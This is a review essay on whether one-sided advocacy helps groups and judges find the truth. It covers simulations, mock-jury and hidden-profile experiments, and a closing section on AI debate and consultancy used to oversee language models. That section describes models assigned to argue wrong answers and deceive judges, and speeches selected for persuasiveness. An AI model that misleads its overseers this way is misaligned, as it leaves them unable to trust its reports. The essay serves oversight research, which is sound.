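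A biased listener gives too much weight to arguments for their own view and too little to arguments against it, and the bias has a stronger effect the surer they are. For a listener who is 80% sure of something and has a bias of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an argument that should triple the odds of their view multiplies them by 4.5, while an opposing argument that should cut the odds to a third only halves them.

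The order of the arguments therefore matters. Suppose a listener with the same bias starts undecided and hears an argument for the wrong answer worth a factor of 4 and one for the right answer worth a factor of 5. An unbiased listener would end up leaning slightly towards the right answer in either order.

| Order | What the second argument counts for | Where the listener ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer first | 3.3 instead of 5 | 1.2 to 1 for the wrong answer |
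| Right answer first | 2.5 instead of 4 | 2 to 1 for the right answer |

Baccini and colleagues ran each setting 30,000 times, using only groups whose members gave the right answer an average probability of more than one half. Before discussion, 83.6% of the groups had a majority for the right answer. After discussion among unbiased listeners, this share fell to 64.7% for groups of 11 and 52.2% for groups of 501.

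Biased listening reduced the damage in small groups but not in large ones. Baccini and colleagues don't think this vindicates the argumentative theory, because the biased groups did better only by changing their minds less.

The model is a hard test for any kind of discussion because speakers who are right and speakers who are wrong draw on equally strong arguments. Even a perfectly careful listener could not tell which side is right from the quality of its arguments. Mercier and Sperber's theory instead assumes that good arguments are easier to find for true claims, as they are in the model of the two research programmes.

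The results changed when one side was more biased than the other. If the members who started out right were more stubborn, their groups did better than unbiased groups of every size. In one experiment with groups of 11 and extreme settings, groups even did better after discussion than in the vote beforehand. If the members who started out wrong were more stubborn, discussion did more harm than it did among unbiased members. A group can't apply this deliberately, since it would have to know who was right. But it may happen unplanned when a question has a checkable answer, because someone who has found the proof has good reason not to change their mind.

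### Stubbornness that keeps options open

Baccini and colleagues also discuss a simulation in which stubborn listeners help for a better reason. Members of a group choose repeatedly between two options, such as two drugs. One works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each round, every member tries the option they think is better 1,000 times and tells their neighbours the result. The difference is so small that the worse drug wins a single comparison nearly half the time.

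As with voters who had unlimited memory, a run of early bad luck can turn everyone against the better option, and then nobody tries it again.

In this model the members report everything but are biased in what they accept. They always accept their own results, but the less likely a neighbour's result seems to them, the more likely they are to ignore it. If they would have given a neighbour's result a 5% chance, they accept it 22% of the time under a mild bias, 5% under a stronger one and 0.25% under the strongest. The more biased the members were, the more often the group agreed on the better option. The bias made them slower to copy one another, so somebody was usually still testing the option that others had given up on.

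The benefit disappeared when members discarded every result below a fixed level of plausibility. Groups then split permanently into camps that couldn't influence each other, and on average fewer members held the right belief. Very low cut-offs sometimes still helped slightly.

Even the helpful form of bias can greatly slow agreement. If the discussion ended early, groups with the helpful bias would look much like groups with the harmful one, so committees with a deadline can't count on the benefit. The bias also adds little when the options are easy to tell apart.

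This is evidence that stubborn listeners can help, rather than advocates, since nobody in the model hides anything. The benefit also depends on new results. A scientist who doubts the consensus can get these by running another trial, but a juror can only go over the same testimony again.

### Advocates and diplomats

In the models so far, the same answer is right for everyone. But people often want different things, as when the members of a hiring committee need different skills from the new colleague. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, simulated groups of six who choose between three options. Option A is best for half of the group and worst for the other half, option B is the reverse, and option C is second best for everybody. There are 90 arguments, and each member starts with 15.

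If members had all 90 arguments, the two halves of the group would disagree. So whenever the whole group agrees, at least some members must be wrong about what is best for them. Stein and colleagues call this ill-informed consensus.

They compared two ways of talking. Advocates usually argue for the option they currently think is best for themselves. Diplomats do the same, except they never argue for the option their listener likes least. The table shows how often groups reached a consensus.

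| | Interests slightly opposed | Interests strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

In the first column, a member's best option is worth 1.2 to them, the second best 1.0 and the worst 0.8. In the second column the values are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4.

When interests are only slightly opposed, members learn little from 15 arguments about which option suits them, so their first impressions are close to random. One option may have an early majority by luck, and advocates then persuade everyone else to support it. Diplomats can't win everyone over this way, because the few members who like the popular option least never hear the case for it.

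When interests are strongly opposed, most members start with a fairly accurate idea of what suits them. Advocates make each half more confident in that idea, and the group's final disagreement reflects the members' real interests. Diplomats avoid this disagreement by arguing for C, and sometimes everyone ends up believing that C is best for them.

If the goal is for people to understand their own interests, advocates do better when the conflict is large and diplomats do better when it is small. Advocates therefore have the advantage where mistakes do more harm. A member who accepts the wrong option gets 0.4 instead of 1.6 when the conflict is large, and 0.8 instead of 1.2 when it is small. Stein and colleagues decline to say which outcome is better, since a group facing a natural disaster may need to reach some decision more than it needs an accurate one.

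Members of these groups forget nothing, and they would abandon their mistaken consensus if they kept talking until everyone had heard everything. But the simulation ends as soon as all six agree. A real committee would probably stop there too, because it would have no reason to continue.

Larger groups make advocates more likely to agree and diplomats less likely, because each member starts with fewer of the 90 arguments. Adding arguments while keeping the group at six members has the opposite effect. Groups that mix advocates and diplomats mostly fall in between. The pattern stays much the same if four or five votes out of six are enough for agreement.

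### Debaters who would rather not change their minds

Mercier and Sperber's division of labour assumes that each side does its share. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, García and colleagues (2025) asked whether two debaters would do so if both want the truth but neither likes changing their mind.

Suppose the debate is about three claims: that a burglar forced the window, that the burglar was an outsider and that the alarm rang. Each claim is true or false, so there are eight possible positions, one of which is correct. An argument such as "the burglar forced the window, so the burglar was an outsider" rules out the two positions in which the burglar forced the window but was an insider. A debater who holds one of these must move to the nearest position that has not been ruled out. At the end, debaters gain a fixed number of points for each true belief and lose one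 point for each time they changed their mind about a claim.

Debaters can choose their premises and conclusions from what either side believes or rejects. The most obvious kind of one-sided argument uses some of the speaker's beliefs to support another. It can never refute the speaker's own position, and when both debaters argue this way, they get much less accurate.

Debate is best at finding the truth when debaters refute positions that somebody actually holds. A debater can refute an opponent by showing that the opponent's beliefs lead to something the opponent rejects. Debaters can also test their own beliefs this way, and both do so in short debates when they care a great deal about the truth.

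Handfield and colleagues found that debaters who care less can go wrong in several ways. In their examples, the debate has an 80% chance of continuing after each step.

- If a true belief is worth 9.5 changes of mind, both debaters test their own positions, which is also the best outcome for the pair.
- If it is worth 4.5, one debater does this and the other takes it easier, with arguments less likely to disturb their own beliefs. The pair ends up somewhat less accurate.
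- If it is worth 2.5, both may refuse to debate at all. They then keep the beliefs they started with, half of which are right by chance.

Accuracy can fall as both debaters come to care more about the truth. At some intermediate levels of concern for the truth, neither debater can settle on one way of arguing, because the other could take advantage of it. Both have to vary their approach unpredictably, like a penalty taker and a goalkeeper, and each has to keep the other from clearly preferring one strategy. The more a debater wants the truth, the more often the opponent has to frustrate them to maintain this balance.

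All of this assumes that nobody accepts a bad argument. If debaters sometimes do, they may rule out the true position, and nothing in the model can bring it back. Similarly, a group of forgetful jurors can't recover a decisive fact once the last member who remembers it forgets it. In a long debate with errors, debaters who run out of things to say can do better than debaters who keep refuting one another, because every further argument is another chance to rule out the true position. Handfield and colleagues found that when errors are frequent, refusing to debate becomes the usual choice.

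The debaters remember every refutation, which is easy with eight positions. With 20 claims there would be more than a million positions, and real debaters could hardly keep track of which were still open.

### Language models as advocates

Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, used language models to test Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory. The models answered questions, criticised each other's answers and then revised their own. Pecher found that debating significantly improved the answers of a suitably varied set of models, even if the individual models were not very good. Pecher attributes this to the debates following the theory's principles, including the need for participants who start from different views.

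The experiment gave the models the full record of each debate. Pecher had found that even the best models misunderstood their role when they saw a shortened record, and sometimes answered the question again instead of criticising an answer. So the results apply to advocates that can see the full record. The method also takes many model calls, because every model criticises every other model in each round. Five models debating 100 questions for three rounds would need 8,000 calls.

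The variety seems to be essential. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), groups of models discussed investment recommendations and judged other models' answers. Modest initial leanings could grow into a consensus on the biased answer. The paper's mathematical model predicts that this happens once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold, and that mixing different kinds of model weakens the effect. The scientists avoided this by starting in equal camps.

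### How the models compare

The table includes the juries that forget at random, whose members are the only ones here that lose evidence after receiving it.

| Model | Where the one-sidedness lies | What limits members | Effect on accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, random forgetting | Stating | Short memory | Helps | Not established |
| Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues | Finding | They miss about half of the objections | Harms, unless the camps start equal | The starting majority finds more objections to the other side |
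| Baccini and colleagues | Weighing, with one-sided stating throughout | They keep a degree of belief and no arguments | Helps small groups a little if all are equally biased | Fewer members change their minds |
| Two options tested repeatedly | Weighing | They learn about an option only while somebody tests it | Mild bias helps, strong bias harms | Mild bias keeps both options in play, strong bias splits the group for good |
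| Stein and colleagues | Stating | Each starts with 15 of 90 arguments | Advocates see their own interests better than diplomats if the conflict is large, and worse if it is small | Advocates reinforce first impressions, good or bad |
| Handfield and colleagues | Choosing arguments that protect one's own beliefs | The debate may end at any time | Usually harms | Each debater leaves the other to do the work |
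| Pecher | Criticising rivals' answers | None on the record of the debate | Helps if the models differ | Models with different starting views correct one another |

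## What have experiments with human judges and groups found?

The simulations assume particular ways of searching for, stating and forgetting evidence. Experiments can show how real people do these things and whether opposed advocates help them.

### Partisan and neutral investigators

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisan lawyers find more evidence than neutral ones. They had 104 first-year law students investigate a stabbing. In a tavern, Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

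The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds. Each extra fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that leftover points would raise their pay. Half of them represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also heard whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The experimenters fixed the share of facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

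Partisans bought more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was against them. In that position, they bought an average of 24.5 facts when facing a neutral opponent and 27.5 when facing a partisan one, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for neutral students.

The economic case for advocates assumes that people search for facts only when it pays, and the neutral students' behaviour weakens that case slightly. They had to pay for each fact and could not earn money from it, yet they bought about as many as partisans with a balanced or favourable case. Students in a short exercise may be keener than officials with a heavy caseload, though.

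When presenting evidence, neutral students passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in the proportions they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. The table shows the share of facts reaching the judge that favoured one party, called A.

| Facts found that favour A | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for A, neutral opponent | Two opposed partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
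| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

When the evidence was balanced, two partisan lawyers gave the judge a balanced picture, because each left out the facts the other presented. When it was uneven, they made the weaker side look stronger than it was, because its lawyer bought more facts. A's lawyer, who had the weaker case, bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, about 6.9, helped A. The opposing lawyer bought 17.0, of which three quarters, about 12.8, helped the other side. If each lawyer presented only the helpful facts, 35% of the facts the judge saw would favour A. If both had bought the same number, the share would have been 25%, the same as in the evidence they found.

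This tilt towards the underdog helps when the lawyers happen to find an unrepresentative sample of the facts and does harm when the sample is accurate. With an accurate sample, a judge who only asked which side had more facts would still pick the right side.

Partisans did not give the judge more evidence, as every arrangement produced an average of 18 to 20 different facts. The experiment stopped before any verdict. Some students had a fictitious opponent, so Lind and colleagues formed the pairs afterwards by matching students in the right roles.

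An earlier experiment by the same three researchers did include decision-makers. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) reports that pre-trial bias affected decisions less when two people presented the facts than when one did. The two conditions differed in the speakers' partisanship as well as their number, so a second neutral speaker might have helped as much.

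### Who should ask the questions?

Lind and colleagues let every lawyer buy facts from the same pool, but in many disputes one party knows something damaging that the other doesn't. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in 2000, which Guerra and colleagues summarise. Two parties disputed a stake in front of a referee. One of them, "Mr. Wrong", ought to lose and knew a fact that discredited his case. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties did all the questioning and the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee did the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

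Which procedure worked better depended on what the opponent, "Mr. Right", knew:

- If Mr. Right knew nothing about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions.
- If Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

A plausible explanation is that a party with a clue knows what to ask and has more reason than a referee to keep asking. Without a clue, that motive helps little. Court orders to hand over documents can provide clues, so such orders may matter as much as the choice of procedure.

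Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at how referees decided when the fact never came out. In Shin's theory, the adversarial judge has the advantage here because they can treat a better-informed party's silence as evidence. Guerra and colleagues report instead that inquisitorial referees decided more accurately. Adversarial referees more often split the stake equally. They may have read too little into silence, as people did in the experiments on selected news.

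Competition looked better in a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, which Guerra and colleagues also summarise. Competition between two expert witnesses induced them to tell the truth, and the jurors who heard them made better decisions.

### Groups that repeat what everyone knows

Jurors deliberate without lawyers, so they must bring out one another's evidence themselves. Psychologists test how well groups do this by giving them a *hidden profile*, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, but facts known to only one member each would reveal a better one.

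Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups every member read all the information, and in others each member read only part of it.

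| Candidate | What each member of a partly informed group read | What the group held between them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good, 4 bad | 8 good, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 1 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| C | 1 good, 1 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |

The students handed back their sheets before the discussion, and they knew that other members might have read different things. Fifteen of the 18 fully informed groups chose A. Only seven of the 38 partly informed groups did, and each of those seven included at least two members who already preferred A. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had started with the most support or tied for the most.

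Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In 17 of the partly informed groups, they arranged the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. Only two of these groups chose A, the right candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups in which members' facts favoured B alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Equal camps did no harm in the model of scientists debating two research programmes, but one of those camps was right. In Stasser and Titus's groups, both camps favoured a wrong candidate, and few members had reason to speak up for A.

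Stasser and Titus gave two reasons for the failure. People feel expected to argue for what they already prefer, which biases what they share. Widely known facts also have more chances to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30%. In a follow-up experiment in 1987, they found that discussion spread private facts well only when there was little to remember and most of it was private.

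### What the groups forgot

Forgetting might explain much of this failure. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the experiment with 24 students at Ohio State University. They paid each student $1 for every good point of the winning candidate, minus 50 cents for every bad point. In the first three rounds, the experimenters collected the fact sheets before the discussion, and groups found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. In the last two rounds, students kept their sheets, and groups almost always found it. Practice may have helped a little, since the rounds with sheets always came last.

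Lightle and colleagues then cut the number of facts. They calculated that groups would now find the best candidate a little over 75% of the time if they pooled everything they remembered, but the groups found that candidate only 35% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from facts that students remembered wrongly. Members could correct each other's mistakes about facts that all four had read, but not about facts that only one had read, and the case for the best candidate depended on those unshared facts. Correcting mistakes also takes time, which may be one reason why groups talk so much about what everyone knows.

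These experiments are relevant to the jury simulation, where biased sharing does best only if members forget at random. Stasser and Titus asked students to list what they remembered before and after the discussion. Afterwards, fully informed groups remembered less of the evidence against the winner, and partly informed groups remembered more of the evidence for the winner. This looks like coherence-minded forgetting. But Lightle and colleagues found that bias in what people remembered played only a minor role, which is closer to random forgetting. They measured memory before the discussion and paid students for accurate recall, so both results may be right. People may forget more or less at random until they have a group decision to defend.

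None of these experiments varied both how one-sidedly members argued and how much they could remember, so none tests the reversal directly. A researcher could test it by asking some groups to argue for their favourites and others to state the most important facts on either side, and letting half the groups in each condition keep their sheets.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group whose members all favour the wrong option could appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against it. In a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, the management scholar Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

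Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups whose members held different facts. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. That would make sense, because an appointed critic who lacks the decisive facts can only prompt the people who have them.

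Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think up further support for the view they already held. Perhaps hearing someone recite an objection makes listeners feel they have dealt with it, while real disagreement makes them wonder whether they are wrong.

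Jurors know that lawyers, like devil's advocates, are assigned the side they argue. The experiments on dissent don't show how much this weakens a lawyer's case, because the devil's advocates in them spoke to people who had already taken a side, and jurors are supposed to be undecided.

### When talking makes a vote worse

Discussion can also harm a group that would have done well without it. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Groups of five decided by majority vote, and each member earned $1 if the group was right. In some sessions the members only voted, while in others they could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes.

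Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of students leaned toward the correct answer before any voting or discussion, and hard if fewer than 40% did.

| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Majority right, no chat | Individual votes right, after chat | Majority right, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

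Chatting made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty. It doubled the accuracy of majority decisions on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones.

Chatting can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate if it leads group members to vote alike. If five people are each right 77% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92% of the time, as it was in the sessions without chat. After chatting, members were each right 81% of the time, which would have produced a correct majority 95% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. Instead, majorities were right about as often as single members, as happens when a group votes as a block.

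The groups therefore gained knowledge, but their members' judgments became less independent. This loss of independence did no harm on hard statements, because when independent voters are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often.

If a group applied this finding by voting without discussion on easy questions and discussing only hard ones, it would probably misjudge which kind it faced, because the hard statements in this experiment were the ones that misled most people.

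### What lawyers can do with a juror's memory

Lawyers choose the order of their evidence, which can matter a great deal. In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had students hear the evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence came either in story order, the order in which events happened, or witness by witness, as in most real trials.

| | Defence in story order | Defence witness by witness |
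|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% voted guilty | 78% voted guilty |
| Prosecution witness by witness | 31% voted guilty | 63% voted guilty |

The evidence was the same in all four cases. The result hardly differed between both sides telling a story and neither doing so, but a side that told a story against one that didn't gained a large advantage. So opposing advocates can cancel each other's influence on how jurors organise the evidence if they are about equally skilled.

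Lawyers can also affect which facts jurors remember. In the study by Lorek and colleagues, mock jurors who recalled more of the incriminating evidence were more likely to convict. If recall drives verdicts, repeating a strong point may help a lawyer more than adding a weak one. An opponent can repeat points too, but a judge has no easy way to bring back a fact that neither lawyer wants to repeat.

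Note-taking barely improved recall in that study, yet keeping the fact sheets made a large difference to the groups that Lightle and colleagues observed. The sheets were complete and correct, whereas a juror's notes contain only what seemed important at the time. A transcript might therefore help jurors more than a notepad. But a complete transcript of a long trial would take weeks to read, so jurors would be limited by reading time instead of memory, and lawyers would again influence which pages they looked at.

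Lorek and colleagues used a half-hour mock trial, so their study can't show how well jurors remember a witness they heard five months earlier, or how much closing speeches make up for what jurors have forgotten.

Partisans can influence what witnesses remember. Psychologists showed volunteers a film of a fight, had a lawyer interview each of them, and took their testimony a week after the film. Volunteers interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to favour that lawyer's client when they testified, and this bias affected other people's judgments of who was responsible. The effect depended on the lawyer, and partisan lawyers with little inclination to manipulate people often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

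### Objections to trials as a way of finding truth

Critics of the adversarial system object that lawyers hide and distort evidence, and that the richer side can do more of both. The Law Association of New Zealand describes the objections of the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, which mainly concern civil cases. He says that parties can leave important facts out of their written claims or withhold them as privileged, that courts exclude evidence that would help to prove a point, and that lawyers use rhetoric mainly to obscure the truth.

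In experiments, partisan law students withheld nearly everything that hurt their side, but two of them together still gave a fair picture when the evidence was balanced. Adversarial questioning did worse when only one party knew the decisive fact. The objection about rhetoric also fits the model by Froeb and colleagues, in which courts favour the more extreme account of the evidence.

Unequal resources are another problem. Guerra and colleagues model a trial as a contest in which the side that spends more wins, except that the party in the right gets a head start, which grows as the judge investigates more independently. If the damages are $100,000 and there is no head start, the party in the right wins only half the time, and the two sides together spend an average of $100,000. A head start of $50,000 halves the spending and raises the chance of a correct result to 62.5%. The model is pessimistic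 because it assumes that spending has nothing to do with who is right. When Guerra and colleagues ran the contest with real participants, a bigger head start led to less spending, more wins for defendants who had taken care, and fewer out-of-court settlements.

Defenders of the adversary system have two kinds of reply. The first is that partisans find more of the truth. The American legal scholar Monroe Freedman wrote in 1970 that giving each side a skilled advocate makes it most likely that all the relevant facts will come out. Lind and colleagues quoted this claim and found that it held only for lawyers with a weak case. The second reply is that the system protects rights, which does not depend on finding facts. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), Freedman argues that the American system is a set of basic rights that protect individual dignity, including the rights to a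 lawyer's effective help, to a jury and to confront witnesses. On this view, a privilege that keeps a true fact from the jury may be justified, and a poor defendant with an incompetent lawyer is missing part of the system itself.

Finkelstein would keep the two sides but let judges call witnesses themselves, take the main role in questioning them and control the appointment of experts. In suitable cases, judges could appoint an independent examiner to question witnesses before the trial. The experiment by Block and colleagues suggests that these changes would help most when one party has no idea what the other is hiding. When that party already has a clue, they would help least, and a judge who took over the questioning could do harm.

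Criminal cases may call for a different arrangement, because a legal system may want to favour the defendant. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, a partisan lawyer facing a neutral one moved the evidence about ten percentage points towards the partisan's client, whatever the strength of the case. They suggest that a country wanting to give defendants a constant advantage could pair a partisan defence lawyer with a neutral prosecutor. West German criminal courts at the time worked roughly this way.

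## Can debate inform a judge who has not read the source?

In the standard test of debate with language models, the only evidence the judge sees is the lines that the debaters quote, whereas jurors hear the witnesses directly, even if they later forget much of what they heard.

The judge has to answer a question about a short story of about 5,000 words by choosing between the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting. Two debaters read the story, and each argues for one of the answers. They may quote from the story, and software marks quotations that match the text as verified. The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

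Hidden-text debate is an extreme case of limited reading. The judge can't open the story at all, and debaters who want to win choose the excerpts, whereas a busy juror with a long transcript can still choose which pages to read.

These experiments don't test forgetting. The judge can reread the whole transcript, which is short enough to read in one sitting. The debaters keep the story, so they can still quote a new line from it in the next round, whereas a jury can't bring up a fact that all its members have forgotten. The experiments can therefore show whether opposing advocates choose evidence well for a judge who hasn't read the source, but not whether one-sided argument helps people who forget.

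Economic theory suggests that debate should work well here. Both debaters know the whole story, want opposite verdicts and can prove what any line of it says. Under those conditions, opposed parties keep even a naive judge from being misled. But the theory assumes that they can show the judge everything, and these debaters have room for only a few sentences.

### Short debates that did not help

The earliest results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The 194 judges were online workers who could open the story but had only 90 seconds to read everything.

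The workers alternated between three versions of the task. On the half or so of the questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, their accuracy was:

- 68.0% with the story alone
- 73.3% with the story and the quotations
- 71.7% with the story, the quotations and the arguments

Of the quotations and the arguments, only the quotations helped. About a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but workers who ignored the arguments did no better or worse than the rest.

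Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers never answered each other, so their second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. One question asked for the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's plea that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and the one defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically make such demands. No bounty hunter appears in the story, but a quotation can't prove that. The counter-argument could instead quote the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

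Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. Without arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Excluding abstentions, they were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the arguments made no difference to the ratio of right to wrong answers.

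Both studies gave judges some access to the story, so a judge could partly do without the debaters. Later researchers closed the story.

### Skilled debaters against a lone consultant

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debating team. The judges never saw the story being debated. After opening statements, the judge could ask questions and decide after each round whether to continue. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a round, including up to 250 of quotation.

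The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the totals matched. The researchers also ran both procedures with GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in place of the human experts.

| Experts | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters, out of 500) |
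|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, debate was ahead of consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that nobody could do better than about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the team added consultancy only four months into data collection and different people took part at different times.

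The judges also stated how sure they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, where they would have scored better by always saying 50% and stopping immediately. Judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time, but they tended to be overconfident, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

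Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debates, found in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, was that the honest debater didn't present important evidence when it was needed. Judges also stopped too soon, and a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

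GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. It was also a poor debater, since 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Michael and colleagues thought debate might start to matter for AI systems once they could argue and deceive as well as people.

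### More persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made models argue better without further training. In their strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and consultancies had the same limit.

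The human judges were 21 people who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers used a separate set of 24 questions to measure how well people did with no help.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from earlier readers who answered a slightly less strictly chosen set of questions, and Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum. Human judges of debates therefore came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

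Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of several models, rated each by how often it won, and then had copies of the same version debate each other. The better a version was at winning, the more often the judge found the truth. With consultants, more persuasive versions led the judge to the truth less often, because selecting for persuasive speeches improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. This suggests that if a company trains a model to convince its judges, including an opponent makes the training safer. The evidence is indirect, because Khan and colleagues selected speeches and did not train the models to convince judges.

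When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than a single model answering alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debate. In both cases, the judge could work on the question itself, and the debaters had no private source.

### When nothing is hidden

These failures suggested that debate might help only a judge who has not read the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the source article. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 served as judges.

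Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge who simply answered the question, the results were much less even:

- With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Every judge did better still by reading the article.
- On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). It made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and it made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.
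- On questions with images, the difference between debating and answering directly could be due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that Gemma 7B was too weak to make use of a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 could not learn anything from debaters that were copies of itself. For the judges in between, which were the relevant ones, debate had a small benefit or none. They suspected that a little training in judging debates would help, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

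### Why consultancy is easy to beat

A procedure can beat consultancy and still be useless, because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described a judge that believed the lone AI about 90% of the time. Suppose a judge does this whatever the consultant argues. If the experimenter assigns the answers, the judge is right

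0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

of the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. On the hidden-article tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly 88% of the time, and the same judge would then be right

0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 80%

of the time. A debate in which the judge was right 76% of the time would look excellent beside the first figure and slightly harmful beside the second. The judge has learned nothing in between and still catches only one wrong consultant in ten.

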